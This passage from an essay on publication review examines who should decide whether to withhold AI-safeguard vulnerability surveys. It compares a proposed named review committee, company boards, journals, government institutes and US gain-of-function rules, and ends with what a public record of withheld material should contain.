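*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the unilateralist's curse affects every group of agents. Agents who allow for the curse in advance, for example by setting a higher threshold for publication, can avoid much of the harm.

I think the unilateralist's curse is a good reason to consult other people before publishing, but it doesn't justify letting the most nervous of them decide. The Ellsberg example matters for surveys of AI safeguards because the people who know most about a weakness often work for the company it would embarrass. A vote among them could keep the public from learning about the weakness only to spare the company embarrassment.

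### Navaie's review committee

Under Navaie's proposed rules for AI safety research, a committee reviews each restriction to decide whether the author may withhold the material. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. They must sign written answers to five questions about the possible misuse, the likely harm, milder measures, the level of restriction, and the date or condition for reviewing it.

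The answers might be fairly short for the researcher's list of ten weaknesses that can still be exploited. Someone without expertise could try all ten in a day, the company can repair them, and the rest of the survey makes sense without them. The committee could restrict the list to vetted readers and review that decision in three months. The committee would struggle to write similar answers for her bibliography, which is a good sign that she should publish it.

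The committee then adds an entry to a public log, including its members' names. Navaie wants specific people to be responsible rather than an anonymous institution, partly so that anyone who objects knows whom to challenge. Outsiders can object through a public channel on three grounds: that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. An objection leads to a second review by a new committee, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

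This is much better than a private conversation between the researcher and her colleague, but Navaie gives no voting rule, so a committee that disagrees would have to choose one. If every member has to approve a restriction, one optimistic member can force a release, and if any member can impose one, a single member can block a release that everyone else supports. A majority rule would avoid both problems.

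More seriously, the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something. An author who wrongly thinks her survey is harmless never has to consult it, so the procedure does little about the unilateralist's curse. And if an author shelves a survey without telling anyone, nobody can challenge the decision because nobody else knows about it.

### Cost and independence

Navaie accepts that his rules would take time and money, but he does not estimate how much of either a review would take. Suppose the researcher spends two days answering the five questions, and two outsiders each spend two days reading the draft and discussing it. That is six days of work, less than a tenth of the roughly 80 working days she spent on the survey. But if a team of two wrote a short post in a week, the same review would add more than half to their work. The team might then publish everything to avoid the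 review, or publish nothing.

Finding the outsiders may be harder than paying for their time. They need to understand the weaknesses, have no stake in the outcome and agree to be named as responsible for a decision that people may later blame for an attack. A large company can find such people more easily than an independent researcher can.

Navaie recognises that his rules could strengthen established companies at the expense of researchers with fewer resources. He proposes that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for independent attempts to refute important claims. That money would pay for checking published work, so funders would need to set aside additional money for reviews of withheld work. A panel shared by several small teams would probably cost less than a new committee for each survey.

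Navaie also points out that a company that adopts the rules alone takes on a burden its competitors avoid, so he proposes that conferences, funders and regulators require them. Nobody has tested whether the committees work. He and a second coder tried his scoring scheme on published papers and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores they both assigned, but this shows only that two people can apply the scheme similarly.

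The procedure is also weaker inside a company. When the necessary knowledge is proprietary, the company's safety team may replace the outside expert. The safety reviewer must have no connection to the study, but the rule does not clearly exclude an employee from another team. For ordinary research, everyone on the committee could therefore work for the company. Navaie requires a named external reviewer once a study claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims that a company uses to justify releasing a system, he requires a standing body that keeps minutes.

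A company's safety staff can be independent of the researcher but not of the company, which pays them and may suffer if her survey leads to bad headlines. They may know the product better than any outsider, and may be willing to tell her that her favourite section is dangerous. Even so, the company should include at least one outsider among the reviewers of any survey of its own weaknesses, whatever type of claim the survey makes.

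### Who reviews such work now?

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues recommended that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams. Such a board could consider an employee's literature survey as easily as a new experiment. But all its members would be insiders, so it would have the weakness just described.

The companies' public statements at that time were less specific. Wasil and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had suggested that the industry might have to end its habit of publishing openly, and that Anthropic said it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Neither statement, as reported, covers who decides or how an outsider could contest the decision.

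Companies can let outsiders read what they withhold from the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists a review by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio describes the review as the first of its kind. The review covered a company's report on its own model, but an outsider could check a withheld survey in the same way.

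Journals and conferences can consider a synthesis because they review whatever authors submit. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on it. One journal paused the milk paper, a synthesis of mostly public facts, for four weeks and then published it. But an author whose paper is rejected can send it to another journal or post it online, so the unilateralist's curse applies to editors as well as research groups.

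Government AI institutes mostly decide whether to publish results of their own tests. For example, NIST's AI centre released general lessons from a contest to attack AI models, while NIST left the report on the Arlington exercise unpublished. An independent author could ask such an institute for advice, since it may know whether attackers already know about a weakness. The author seems to have no duty to follow that advice.

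### American policy on dangerous biology

Biology has the most developed review system. In 2024, the US government issued a policy on dual-use life-science research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, approved on 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy.

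The new rules ban federal funding for work with a biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, if the consequences for society could be serious. If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, the researcher goes through three stages:

1. She declares the risk in writing before applying for money.
2. A committee of at least five experts at her institution, with no conflicts of interest, helps her weigh the risks and benefits and plan safeguards.
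3. A single national review body advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.

The national body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say their work carries no such risk. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy provides no way to appeal a recommendation, though agencies could add one in their own guidance.

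A synthesis of published results would almost certainly fall outside these rules. They list information hazards as a possible harm, but only when the hazard comes from research with a biological agent. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. For example, it bans funding for creating mirror organisms but would not have required a review of the 2024 article that warned about them.

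According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the administration chose to have a group of agencies monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous experiments.

The dispute over these rules also shows the risk of giving reviewers broad powers and vague criteria. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* ("New US rules on high-risk pathogen research cause controversy among scientists"), published by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 were to stay paused, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

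Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a related worry that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. It gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's planned start date, so this was a prediction. The paused projects are firmer evidence because the researchers had already lost months of work.

NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, has proposed that every institution it supports keep a current list of its biosafety committee's members on its website. An AI company could do the same for its publication reviewers at almost no cost.

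The researcher's survey would fare differently under each system:

| Who decides | What they review | Could they review her survey? | How could someone object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company review board | Employees' planned publications | Yes, if she works there | Usually only from inside the company |
| Journal or conference | Papers that authors submit | Yes, if she submits it | She can publish elsewhere |
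| Government AI institute | Mainly its own tests and reports | Only as an adviser | In the US, a records request for the institute's own reports |
| US life-science reviewers | Federally funded work with biological agents | No | The policy has no appeal |
| Navaie's proposed committee | Decisions to withhold research material | Yes, if she wants to withhold part of it | A second review by a new committee |

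An independent researcher who posts her survey online can avoid every existing reviewer, so she would have to arrange her own review. Three reviewers would be enough: one who defends AI systems, one who attacks them professionally, and one from another field with no stake in whether she publishes. She could agree in advance to accept the majority's decision on the few disputed pages and keep control of the rest.

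### What should the record contain?

If the reviewers decide to withhold those pages, outsiders need a way to tell whether safety was the real reason. Navaie's log is a good start, but he describes its contents in two ways. In his account of the committee, an entry gives the level of restriction, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of those who signed. His later list of measures against cheating adds the reason and who can have access. Outsiders need the longer version, because the level and date could be the same whether a company feared an attack or a lawsuit.

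Even the longer version would not show everything. A useful record of a withheld synthesis would contain at least the following:

- **The addition.** The record should say what kind of thing the synthesis adds to its public sources, such as test results or a ranking. If the author cannot name an addition, the mosaic principle gives her no reason to withhold anything.
- **The route to harm.** It should describe in general terms who could use the addition and what it would save them.
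- **Separate reasons.** If the author withholds one page for safety and another to protect a trade secret, the record should list them separately.
- **The people.** It should name the reviewers, their employers and any financial interest in the outcome, and give the number who disagreed.
- **The remainder.** It should say what the author has published, whom she has warned and how a defender can ask for the rest.
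- **The end.** It should give a review date, the event that would justify release and the way to object.

In her entry, the researcher might write that she has withheld the names of ten tested weaknesses because a beginner could use them at once. She would add that the company received the names in March, that she has published the other 28 pages, and that all three reviewers agreed and will meet again in June or when the company reports a repair. An outsider who hasn't seen the list can still check several of these statements by reading the 28 pages, asking the company whether it received a warning, and finding out whether the reviewers met in June.

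A company that withheld harmless pages to avoid embarrassment would find such an entry awkward to write, because it would have to explain why the pages were missing or publish them. It could still lie about pages nobody else has seen, so someone outside the company has to read the original and confirm that each withheld passage fits the stated reason.

If there were too many decisions to read, an outside reader could check a random sample. Suppose the company misuses the safety exception eight times, and the reader examines each decision with a probability of 25%, the highest share of declarations that the American biology reviewers may audit. The reader would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.75^8) of examining at least one of the eight. This works only if the company logs every decision to withhold and cannot choose which ones the reader sees.
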